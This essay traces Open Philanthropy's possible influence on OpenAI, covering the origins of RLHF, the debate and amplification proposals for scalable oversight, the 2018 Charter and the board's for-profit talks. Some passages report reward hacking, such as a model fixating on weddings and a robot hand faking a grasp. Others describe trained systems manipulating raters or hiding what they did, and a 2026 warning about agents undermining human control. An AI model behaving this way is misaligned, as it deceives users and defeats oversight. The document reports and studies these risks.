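The acknowledgements in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" don't mention Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy. Christiano and colleagues thanked nine people for reading drafts, the contractors for their comparisons, and OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the collaboration. Their silence about the funder is only weak evidence that it had no role, since salaried researchers seldom thank their employer's donors and the grant was not for any particular project. But Amodei and Christiano had thanked Karnofsky in 2016, so they would probably have done so again if he had contributed much to this paper.

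OpenAI didn't need the grant to afford the work either. At OpenAI's average cost per employee for 2017, its three authors would have cost about $650,000 for five months, even if they had worked on nothing else. That is a little over 2% of what OpenAI spent that year.

We know how one decision about the project was made. Christiano had considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that using real people straight away would be more compelling. This steered the project and probably added a lot to the paper's influence, but it came from a colleague. Amodei shared a house with Karnofsky and may have discussed the decision with him, though nobody has suggested that Karnofsky had a view on the design of the experiment.

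A much smaller grant is more likely to have influenced this research. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was preparing to give out about $6 million of Musk's money for research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy thought this wouldn't cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000. Amodei, already an advisor to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first round of applications.

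Christiano, then still at Berkeley, was one of the winners and received $50,000. He proposed to study AI systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved, according to the summary on the Future of Life Institute's page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). A reward model similarly uses a prediction in place of an absent person. "Concrete Problems" acknowledges the award, so the money paid for some of Christiano's work on the agenda.

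Open Philanthropy mentioned Christiano's project approvingly but did not say whether its own money or Musk's had paid for it. It had contributed about a sixth of the total, and it believed that the extra money went to proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Here too, the funders selected a project whose subject Christiano had chosen himself. But $50,000 can pay for a good deal of a doctoral student's time, and he received it before he had a laboratory to pay him.

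The grant to OpenAI looks like selection as well. By March 2017 the people, the idea and the partner at DeepMind were in place, and OpenAI could pay for the experiments. The money had more opportunity to affect later work, when the team was larger and the research more expensive.

### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano wanted to try the method on language. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype, but it did not look promising because the language models of the time were too weak. Christiano then hoped to have a working version in the first half of 2018, which was far too optimistic. Irving, who had joined in the meantime, started a larger team in 2018, which reported its results the following year in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

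The team had to build a lot of software for training large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. Open Philanthropy's grant probably paid for part of this, but the work may not have depended on it. OpenAI has never described what it would have cut if money had been short, and Irving already wanted to work on language models when he arrived.

The basic procedure is the same for text. The language model writes two answers or summaries, a person picks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict the choice. For *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired a few contractors instead of using a crowd of anonymous online workers, and took great care over the quality of their judgements.

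Reward hacking also occurred in text generation. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story about an OpenAI language model rewarded for positive sentiment. The researchers trained it for too long, and it learned to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about one whatever the prompt.

The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Anthropic used it to train Claude. Work that began as safety research thus helped make AI products people wanted to use, and some people who worry about AI risk consider this a serious drawback. One critic argued that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success and that ChatGPT did as much to speed up AI as about $10 billion of investment.

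Christiano disagreed. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought OpenAI could have made something very similar to ChatGPT by training a model on examples of good dialogue, and that other people would have developed RLHF eventually.

A few days seems low, given how Google and others reacted to ChatGPT. But the critic's figure looks too high, because GPT-4 came out less than four months later and would probably have had a similar effect. If the argument that someone else would have developed RLHF is right, Open Philanthropy deserves less blame for supporting the laboratory that did it, but also less credit for any safety benefit.

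When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He said this could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done, and he thought recent incidents suggested that the danger was no longer only theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His warning applies to reinforcement learning in general, whether the reward comes from an automatic test or a model of human preferences.

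## Research case: debate and amplification

Training an AI system on human preferences works only if people can tell which behaviour is better. That is easy when a simulated robot attempts a backflip, but not when an AI system offers two designs for a city's transit network, each based on thousands of forecasts. In 2018 OpenAI's safety team published two proposals for supervising such work. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, and an AI system learns from the combined answers.

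Both proposals are forms of scalable oversight, one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda. That agenda illustrated the problem with a cleaning robot whose supervisor was too busy to answer all its questions. By 2018 the team was more worried that supervisors would not know the answers. It designed both proposals for AI systems more capable than the people supervising them, although most systems at the time were much less capable than people. The proposals are the clearest evidence in the team's published work that it was thinking about long-term risk.

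### Work that nobody can check

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei sorted tasks by where the training signal comes from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well, but no single person can reliably judge an economic policy or the security of a large computer network. Developers could wait for real outcomes, but for a transit system each new result might take ten years.

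Developers often use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained to maximise this measure might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A better view of the scene exposed the robot hand's false grasp, but there may be no such fix when the work is too complicated for people to follow.

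### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two debaters see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. Developers would train an AI system by having it play against itself, and a reward model could judge most of the practice games. After training, the system could answer questions without holding a debate.

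Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so training will reward honesty. Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the person's mind. A judge who stopped after Alice's point about the passport would have chosen Alaska without knowing about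 the express service.

Alice would lose if she changed her answer from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii were the best choice, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Holding debaters to their first answers keeps debates short. If every statement had ten sensible replies, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, and the judge would follow only one of them. But if both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best reply at every step, so the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a novice at Go can tell which of two experts played better by watching one game and counting the score.

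### What a weak judge could decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems need, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Roughly speaking, such a program is fast enough to use.

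Working alone, the program can solve the problems in a class called P. If someone gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also solve problems in the class NP, which includes many puzzles that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. Learning from human preferences is like NP, because the person only has to recognise a good result, not produce one. In a debate, an opponent also attacks the proposal, and the judge learns whether it can withstand the best objection. Longer debates can settle harder questions, and if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

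Counting prime numbers is one of these problems. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500, and the judge has no time to test a million numbers. Alice has to say how many there are in each half. She can truthfully give 41,538 for the lower half, but must then claim 36,962 for the upper half, which has 36,960. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it in two and give a count for each part. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

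The mathematical result assumes perfect debaters and a judge that never makes a mistake in its small part of the work. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### The handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues had no AI systems that were better than people at most tasks, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. One had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. The judge, a neural network trained on random pixels from the inked parts of other digits, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed.

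| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | After a debate, if the liar can change its story | After a debate, if the liar must name a digit first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% in the result usually quoted from this experiment, but the two figures come from different tasks. The judge on its own chose among ten digits, while in those debates it chose only between the two that the debaters had named. The researchers partly compensated for this by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as a loss if any lie worked. When the liar could change its answer, the judge still chose among all ten digits, and debate raised its accuracy by only 12 to 15 percentage points.

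Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, for example, because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. A truthful debater can therefore lose because the rules keep it from presenting the evidence it needs.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether training makes AI systems honest. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, and the researchers had decided in advance which one would lie. The experiment involved no human judge and no language. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult when the players knew the game, but this was an impression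 from informal play.

### Splitting questions

Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* illustrates the other proposal with a simple example. Someone asks a machine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and it can't answer. The person then asks how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The machine gives 360 grams for salt and two kilograms for sugar. The person can then conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble, so together they have answered a question that was too hard for the machine alone.

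In amplification, developers train the machine to give the combined answer directly. It can then help with somewhat harder questions, and they repeat the process. One task Christiano and colleagues used is like following a card through a pack of 64 that is always shuffled in the same way. To find where the card will be after 13 shuffles, one can ask where it will be after six, where a card in that position will be after six more, and where one last shuffle will send it.

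At first the AI model answers at random. The combined system can still work out two or three shuffles, because that takes only the rule for a single shuffle, which it can look up. The model then learns to give those answers in one step. With its help the combined system can work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. A second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions, so the expert has to split only a few. The finished model doesn't have to follow the same steps and may find a better method.

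Christiano and colleagues tried this on five tasks, with a program in place of the human expert.

| Task | How the program splits it | Times the program had to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated shuffles | Halve the number of shuffles | 7,000 |
| Find a value defined by other values | Find those values, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Find the label of a group of linked points | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
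| Find the shortest path in a network | Find the first step, then ask how far remains | 24,000 |
| Add up all entries that match a pattern with blanks | Fill one blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but the ordinary method used tens of millions of correct answers, which nobody could supply for a task that people can't do.

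Errors can build up as questions get harder. If an answer depends on two others that are each right 99% of the time, it will be right only about 98% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Christiano and colleagues saw some of this loss, but the model still learned the tasks. Their results show that the training loop can work when somebody already knows a good way to split the question. They acknowledged that they had not shown whether people can split the questions that matter in real life.

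### Questions that resist splitting

Christiano had described the difficulty himself in *Capability amplification*. He imagined a large group of people who have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, though each works for only one day and none has encountered calculus before. Probably none of them could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group, but they would still have to write sentences that explain it correctly. He thought this sounded like a hard problem.

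In 2018 he and his colleagues replied that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one, the model can learn from the group's answers. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics. To compare two transit designs, for example, a person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and possible problems, then split each of those questions again. The person would still decide how much weight to give each answer, and the researchers hoped the model would learn these value judgements in the process.

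Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized the proposal in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI posted in May 2018. He could not find any concrete version in which all the parts worked at once. He also didn't see how many limited agents could add up to a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running the code of a powerful AI system that none of them understood. Christiano answered that he wanted to start with weak agents that were not pursuing harmful aims, combine them without introducing harmful aims, and repeat. This explains Christiano's goal, but Yudkowsky doubted that it was possible, and the relativity example gives some reason to agree with him.

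Debate avoids part of the problem because the human judge doesn't have to think of the right questions. An AI opponent looks for the weak point and shows it to the judge, but the judge still has to understand it.

### Persuasive falsehoods

People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater could win by telling judges what they want to hear. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training people to judge, or limiting debate to questions people can judge well. They expected debate to work with a good enough judge, but they didn't know whether ordinary people were good enough.

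"AI Safety via Debate" also acknowledges that training an AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but argues that debate trains an opponent to expose the deception. If both debaters were instead rewarded when they appeared honest, they could agree on the same lie. The protection depends on the opponent being about as capable as the liar, which is one reason for having a system debate a copy of itself.

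In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original method assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which may take more computing power than the debater has. If the number doubles with each additional part of a problem, a problem with 50 parts requires about a million billion steps. They designed forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the liar uses exponentially many. Their method also covers AI systems that behave partly at random, which the 2018 paper had left as an open problem.

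These are mathematical results and can't show how well real judges cope. Tests of debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reached the favourable conclusion in its title, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reached a much less favourable one. In the 2026 work, a plan fixed the evidence, position and conclusion of each speech, and separate instructions on style could change only how the speaker connected the facts to the conclusion. This test is useful because a judge who changes sides when only the style changes is not responding to better evidence. If such biases are common, a debater can mislead people without saying anything false, so its opponent may have no lie to expose.

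Researchers have continued to work on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlined how a developer might use debate in a structured argument that an AI system is safe. Irving co-wrote it seven years after he proposed debate at OpenAI. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

### Christiano's writing before the grant

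*Capability amplification* first appeared on 2 October 2016, five or six months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI. It already contained the central idea of using a weak system repeatedly to build a stronger one. Christiano said he had previously called the process "bootstrapping", so the idea was older than the essay.

Christiano also referred to "HCH", the subject of his essay *Humans Consulting HCH*. HCH is an idealised form of amplification in which a person can consult a machine that perfectly imitates them, which can consult another such machine, and so on without end. Nobody could build it, but Christiano thought it was the best precise description he had of a person's considered judgement.

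He had joined OpenAI as an intern before the October essay, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016). He had chosen the problem before OpenAI existed. In the project that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015, he planned to help people oversee AI systems "in domains that are too complex for them to reason about unaided", which is very close to the aim of both 2018 papers.

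Christiano credited that award in his October essay. Open Philanthropy had added money to the programme, so it may have paid for some of this writing. In a later review, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the funding cut-off when it decided to contribute, but it did not say whether Christiano's was one of them.

Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, may have mattered more than the money. He sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four would probably have failed in the first round without him. The review did not name the four, but if Christiano's was among them, Amodei helped to fund research that he later worked on.

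When Open Philanthropy made its larger grant in 2017, Christiano was already working at OpenAI and had described amplification in public. This is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy chose to support an existing line of research, and there is no sign that the grant discussions affected his choice of subject.

The case is a little less clear for debate. Irving and colleagues said they discovered it while trying to understand amplification better, so the idea came from Christiano's existing research. But Irving joined OpenAI after the grant, which may have helped to pay him, and the paper came out 14 months after the announcement. A forum post about it, *AI Safety via Debate*, described its three authors as "the OpenAI safety team". If that was literally true, the team had gained only one person since July 2017, even though Karnofsky had joined the board intending to argue for more work on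 alignment.

Christiano changed his mind about who should work on amplification. In October 2016 he thought it was unlikely to be a good subject for machine-learning researchers and recommended it to people with a philosophical focus. Two years later he published machine-learning experiments on it with Amodei and Buck Shlegeris, who had done the work while at OpenAI. The most likely reason is that he now worked with machine-learning researchers every day, in a laboratory that Open Philanthropy helped fund.

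## Policy case: the 2018 Charter and the retreat from full openness

OpenAI's founders promised in December 2015 to encourage publication and to spread AI broadly. In April 2018 OpenAI warned in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it expected to publish less in future. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have caused this change, although it had disagreed with the original emphasis, and its grant and Karnofsky's board seat came between the two statements. Emails that became public during Musk's lawsuit show that in January 2016, fourteen months before Open Philanthropy announced the grant, the founders already expected to become less open.

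### What the founders thought in 2016

The argument for spreading AI widely was about power. In a draft of the launch announcement, Musk described AI as "an extension of all individual human wills" and wanted to keep control of it from becoming too concentrated. Brockman later gave a fuller reason, writing that many AI systems with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

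Openness works as a safeguard only if nobody gets far ahead. Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blog Slate Star Codex published an essay called "Should AI Be Open?", which Sutskever summarised for his colleagues. The essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes enormously more capable in a short time. If that happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, and everyone else's systems would have little time to catch up.

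A sender whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016, warning him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied within an hour that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email five minutes later.

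In March, Brockman drafted a public version for a fact checker at the magazine *Wired*. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach for now, but it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording. Altman had expected limits on openness before OpenAI existed. In the plan he sent Musk in June 2015, he wrote that he wanted "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back.

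These emails are good evidence because the founders had no reason to please Open Philanthropy in them, but they don't rule out informal influence. Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued in early 2016 about how much to tell the public about AI, and that conversation could have affected Brockman's answers to *Wired*. But Karnofsky didn't need a grant or a board seat to have that conversation. Open Philanthropy also listed the blog post "Should AI Be Open?" among the sources for its grant page, so the post may have influenced both the funder and the founders.

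The disagreement that Open Philanthropy saw fade before the grant may have been mostly about public statements. OpenAI had a reason to sound more open than its founders expected to be, since openness attracted researchers. Its official language also changed slowly. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the mission in OpenAI's 2016 tax filing still included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities". OpenAI shortened the statement in 2018, and by 2024 had reduced it to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

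After the grant, the founders also heard arguments for secrecy that had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper story about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied that he agreed completely. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, publishing its research might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded Karpathy's message to Sutskever and Brockman about ten weeks before the Charter came out.

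### A report on misuse

Karnofsky had planned to argue for more policy analysis, and Open Philanthropy had hoped to improve OpenAI's links with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Less than a year after the grant announcement, OpenAI staff and researchers from the institute published a long policy report together.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered how people might use AI to do deliberate harm over the next five years. They expected it to make some familiar attacks much cheaper. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster spends time writing a message to deceive one particular victim. If software can write the messages, the fraudster can send convincing ones tailored to each of many victims. They also discussed swarms of tiny drones, automated surveillance, and the use of synthetic text, images and audio to impersonate people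 or sway public opinion.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers let the risk of misuse influence what they worked on, and warn the relevant people when they could foresee a harmful application. Their advice on publication was more tentative, and they did not call for a general end to open publication. They wanted the field to explore assessing the risks of some work before publishing it. They also suggested central access, in which a developer licenses others to use a system without handing it over, and ways of sharing results that would favour safety and security.

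Seven of the 26 authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and four at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Michael Page were at OpenAI, and Helen Toner was at Open Philanthropy. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who was then at Stanford, had both advised Open Philanthropy on AI. The others came from universities, think tanks, a computer-security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group. The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Clark third, Toner fourth and Amodei last.

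So a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, alongside one of OpenAI's policy staff, did much of the work on a report that questioned full openness and came out two months before the Charter. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the technical research. But the project grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, the month before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. Clark had been responsible for policy at OpenAI since the previous August and could have met the Oxford researchers without Karnofsky's help. The grant talks were under way or already over by the time of the workshop, and it is unclear whether they led to any introductions.

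Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out the danger that competing groups would neglect safety to win. OpenAI addressed that danger in the Charter.

### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published the Charter on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines Wiki. In it, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the next day that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

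**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The founders still worried about power, but while they had wanted to spread AI itself at the launch, they now promised to spread its benefits, as Sutskever had suggested in 2016. OpenAI had already made this change publicly before the grant, since Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's mission in March 2017 as building safe AI and distributing the benefits widely and evenly.

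OpenAI also declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It expected to need a lot of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Altman was already working on a way to raise money from large companies, so these conflicts were a practical concern.

**Long-term safety.** OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to use that research. Its most unusual promise in the Charter was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

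If rivals trusted this promise, a laboratory in the lead could take the time to finish its safety checks, which would answer Ben Hoffman's complaint about the pressure on DeepMind.

But rivals had reason to doubt this promise. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and cared enough about safety. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but nobody knows how to measure that chance, and OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. If two laboratories are nearly level, each may think it is the leader and wait for the other to stop. OpenAI also made no promise to stop competing with careless rivals, although a race against one might well be the most dangerous kind.

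OpenAI kept repeating the promise for years. When it created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause. OpenAI's new principles from April 2026 omit the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, and it still included the clause.

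**Technical leadership.** OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. Amodei had made a similar argument in 2017, as had Open Philanthropy in justifying the grant. This aim is in tension with the promise to assist a rival, because staying near the front would keep up the pressure on the leader until OpenAI dropped out.

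**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. At the time this included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This division makes sense because a safety method does the most good if every laboratory can use it. But OpenAI did not explain how it would choose which results to withhold, or mention Karpathy's commercial reason for withholding them.

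Nine days later, in written testimony to Congress, Clark (2018) listed public policy work among OpenAI's contributions, along with safety research, new algorithms, and software that played the video game Dota 2. He also said that much of OpenAI's research aimed to advance AI capabilities. OpenAI was doing the kind of policy work Karnofsky had wanted, but he had not turned the organization into a policy institute.

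### Who wrote the Charter

OpenAI did not say who drafted the Charter. It credited feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI" and described the Charter as a strategy it had refined over two years. That would put the start of the work around April 2016, almost a year before the grant, though the description is too vague to support a firm conclusion.

On 2 April 2018, Altman sent a nearly final draft of the Charter to Musk, who had left the board in February. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. OpenAI then made only small changes. The draft said AGI had to outperform people at most economically valuable creative work, and the present version omits "creative". In the present version, OpenAI also promises to act "diligently" instead of "assiduously".

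Earlier documents contain most of the main ideas:

| Idea in the Charter | Earlier version | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No single group should win at everyone else's expense | Brockman tells Musk he wants "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company" | November 2015 |
| Share the benefits, and less of the science as AGI gets closer | Sutskever's reply about "Should AI Be Open?" | January 2016 |
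| Safety work requires being at the forefront | Amodei's podcast interview | July 2017 |
| OpenAI has a fiduciary duty to humanity | Brockman's email to Musk about the moral high ground | January 2018 |
| Don't race to the end at the cost of safety | The same email | January 2018 |

Brockman may have helped write the Charter, since his January 2018 email is so close to parts of it. He could also have borrowed the phrases from a draft colleagues were already discussing.

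Amodei is the only member of the safety team reported to have had a part in the Charter. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that his private notes show him arguing for its "merge and assist" clause. The summary is unclear about whether he proposed the clause in 2018 or only defended it in 2019, when it was his main safety demand during negotiations with Microsoft. The notes are also his own account, and he now runs a competitor. But he had been trying to interest OpenAI in cooperation between laboratories since at least 2017, so it is plausible that the clause was his idea.

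Karnofsky was one of two directors responsible for overseeing safety and governance, so he very likely read a draft. But OpenAI did not credit him by name, Altman did not mention him when he sent the text to Musk, and none of these documents records a contribution from him. If he did change something, it was more likely the promise to assist a rival than the passage on publishing, because the founders had agreed to become less open long before he joined the board, whereas their earliest statement about competition was only a general wish. The similarity between the Charter and Open Philanthropy's views isn't enough to show that he changed the text, since Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes effective altruism's kind of AI safety as part of OpenAI "from the very beginning".

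### The first use of the publishing principle

The Next Web (2020), summarising an article by Hao, reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter.

The Charter's passage on publishing had its first prominent test in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the others, along with the training data and training code. It cited the Charter and said that people might use the full model to write misleading news or impersonate others, as Brundage and colleagues had warned in a 2018 report. It called the decision an experiment and released the larger versions in stages, ending with the largest that November. Amodei, whose team had launched GPT-2, and Clark had both helped write that report, so OpenAI did not need Karnofsky to suggest holding the model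 back.

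## The board seat and the plans for a for-profit OpenAI

Karnofsky could only advise OpenAI's researchers and managers, but he had a vote when the board decided on OpenAI's legal form. While he was a director, OpenAI's leaders twice planned to create a for-profit company. They tried to set one up with Musk in 2017 and failed. In 2018 they designed another without Musk, and in March 2019 they announced it as OpenAI LP.

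### What one vote was worth

Karnofsky's *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* describes a board of directors as the people who formally control a nonprofit. Directors vote on its largest decisions, question its executives, and appoint and remove its officers. Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's directors could remove the chief executive without consulting anyone, even Microsoft, which had backed the company with billions of dollars. A single director can ask questions, argue or resign, but needs a majority to do anything more.

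| Date | Directors of the OpenAI nonprofit | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2017 | Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, Musk, Sutskever | 5 |
| Late February 2018 | Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, Sutskever | 4 |
| March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Sutskever, Sue Yoon | 8 |

The first row is an inference from the list OpenAI published when Musk left. It fits a March 2018 email in which Zilis told Musk that D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, might become the "fifth" director in his place. In it she also reminded Musk that he was still technically on the board and had to send Altman a resignation backdated to February.

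Suppose a motion needs a majority of the whole board and every other director is equally likely to vote for or against it. On a board of five, Karnofsky's vote decides the outcome only if the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. On a board of eight, his vote is decisive only if exactly four of the other seven are in favour, which has a 27% chance.

After Musk left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three of the four votes, so Karnofsky could not have stopped anything they agreed on. By March 2019 he was one of five directors who did not work for OpenAI, and those five could outvote the three who did.

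During the 2017 talks, Musk told Sutskever that there is "basically never a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal", provided the directors are good, smart people. If Musk was right, Karnofsky's arguments mattered more than his vote, but they are much harder to trace.

### The talks with Musk

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at his brain-implant company, Neuralink, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). On 13 July 2017 Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. A week later Brockman suggested that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit through 2017, start a for-profit for research and hardware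 in 2018, and set up a government project later.

The founders wanted a company because they needed money for computers. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that its program for the video game Dota 2 kept improving as researchers gave it more computing power. The founders concluded that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing a year. When the program beat one of the world's best players in August 2017, Musk called this the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Later that month his money manager, Jared Birchall, asked whether to keep withholding Musk's usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk said yes.

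On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a list of questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted settled. She thought they would accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. After that, they wanted an ironclad guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

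The talks continued anyway. A table of proposed shares from September gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders 11% each, leaving about 16% for everyone else. Sutskever suggested that Musk have three seats on the company's board and the other founders one each. Musk wanted to appoint four members. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16, which would leave him with a third or a quarter of the votes. On 15 September Birchall registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

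Musk's plan for the board reserved seats for his own appointees, the other founders, future investors and independent directors, but none for the nonprofit. He said in a call that month that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form", according to notes that OpenAI published in January 2026. Karnofsky could therefore have kept his seat on the nonprofit's board while the important decisions moved to a company where he had no vote. That would have been a good reason to object, whatever he thought of for-profit companies in general.

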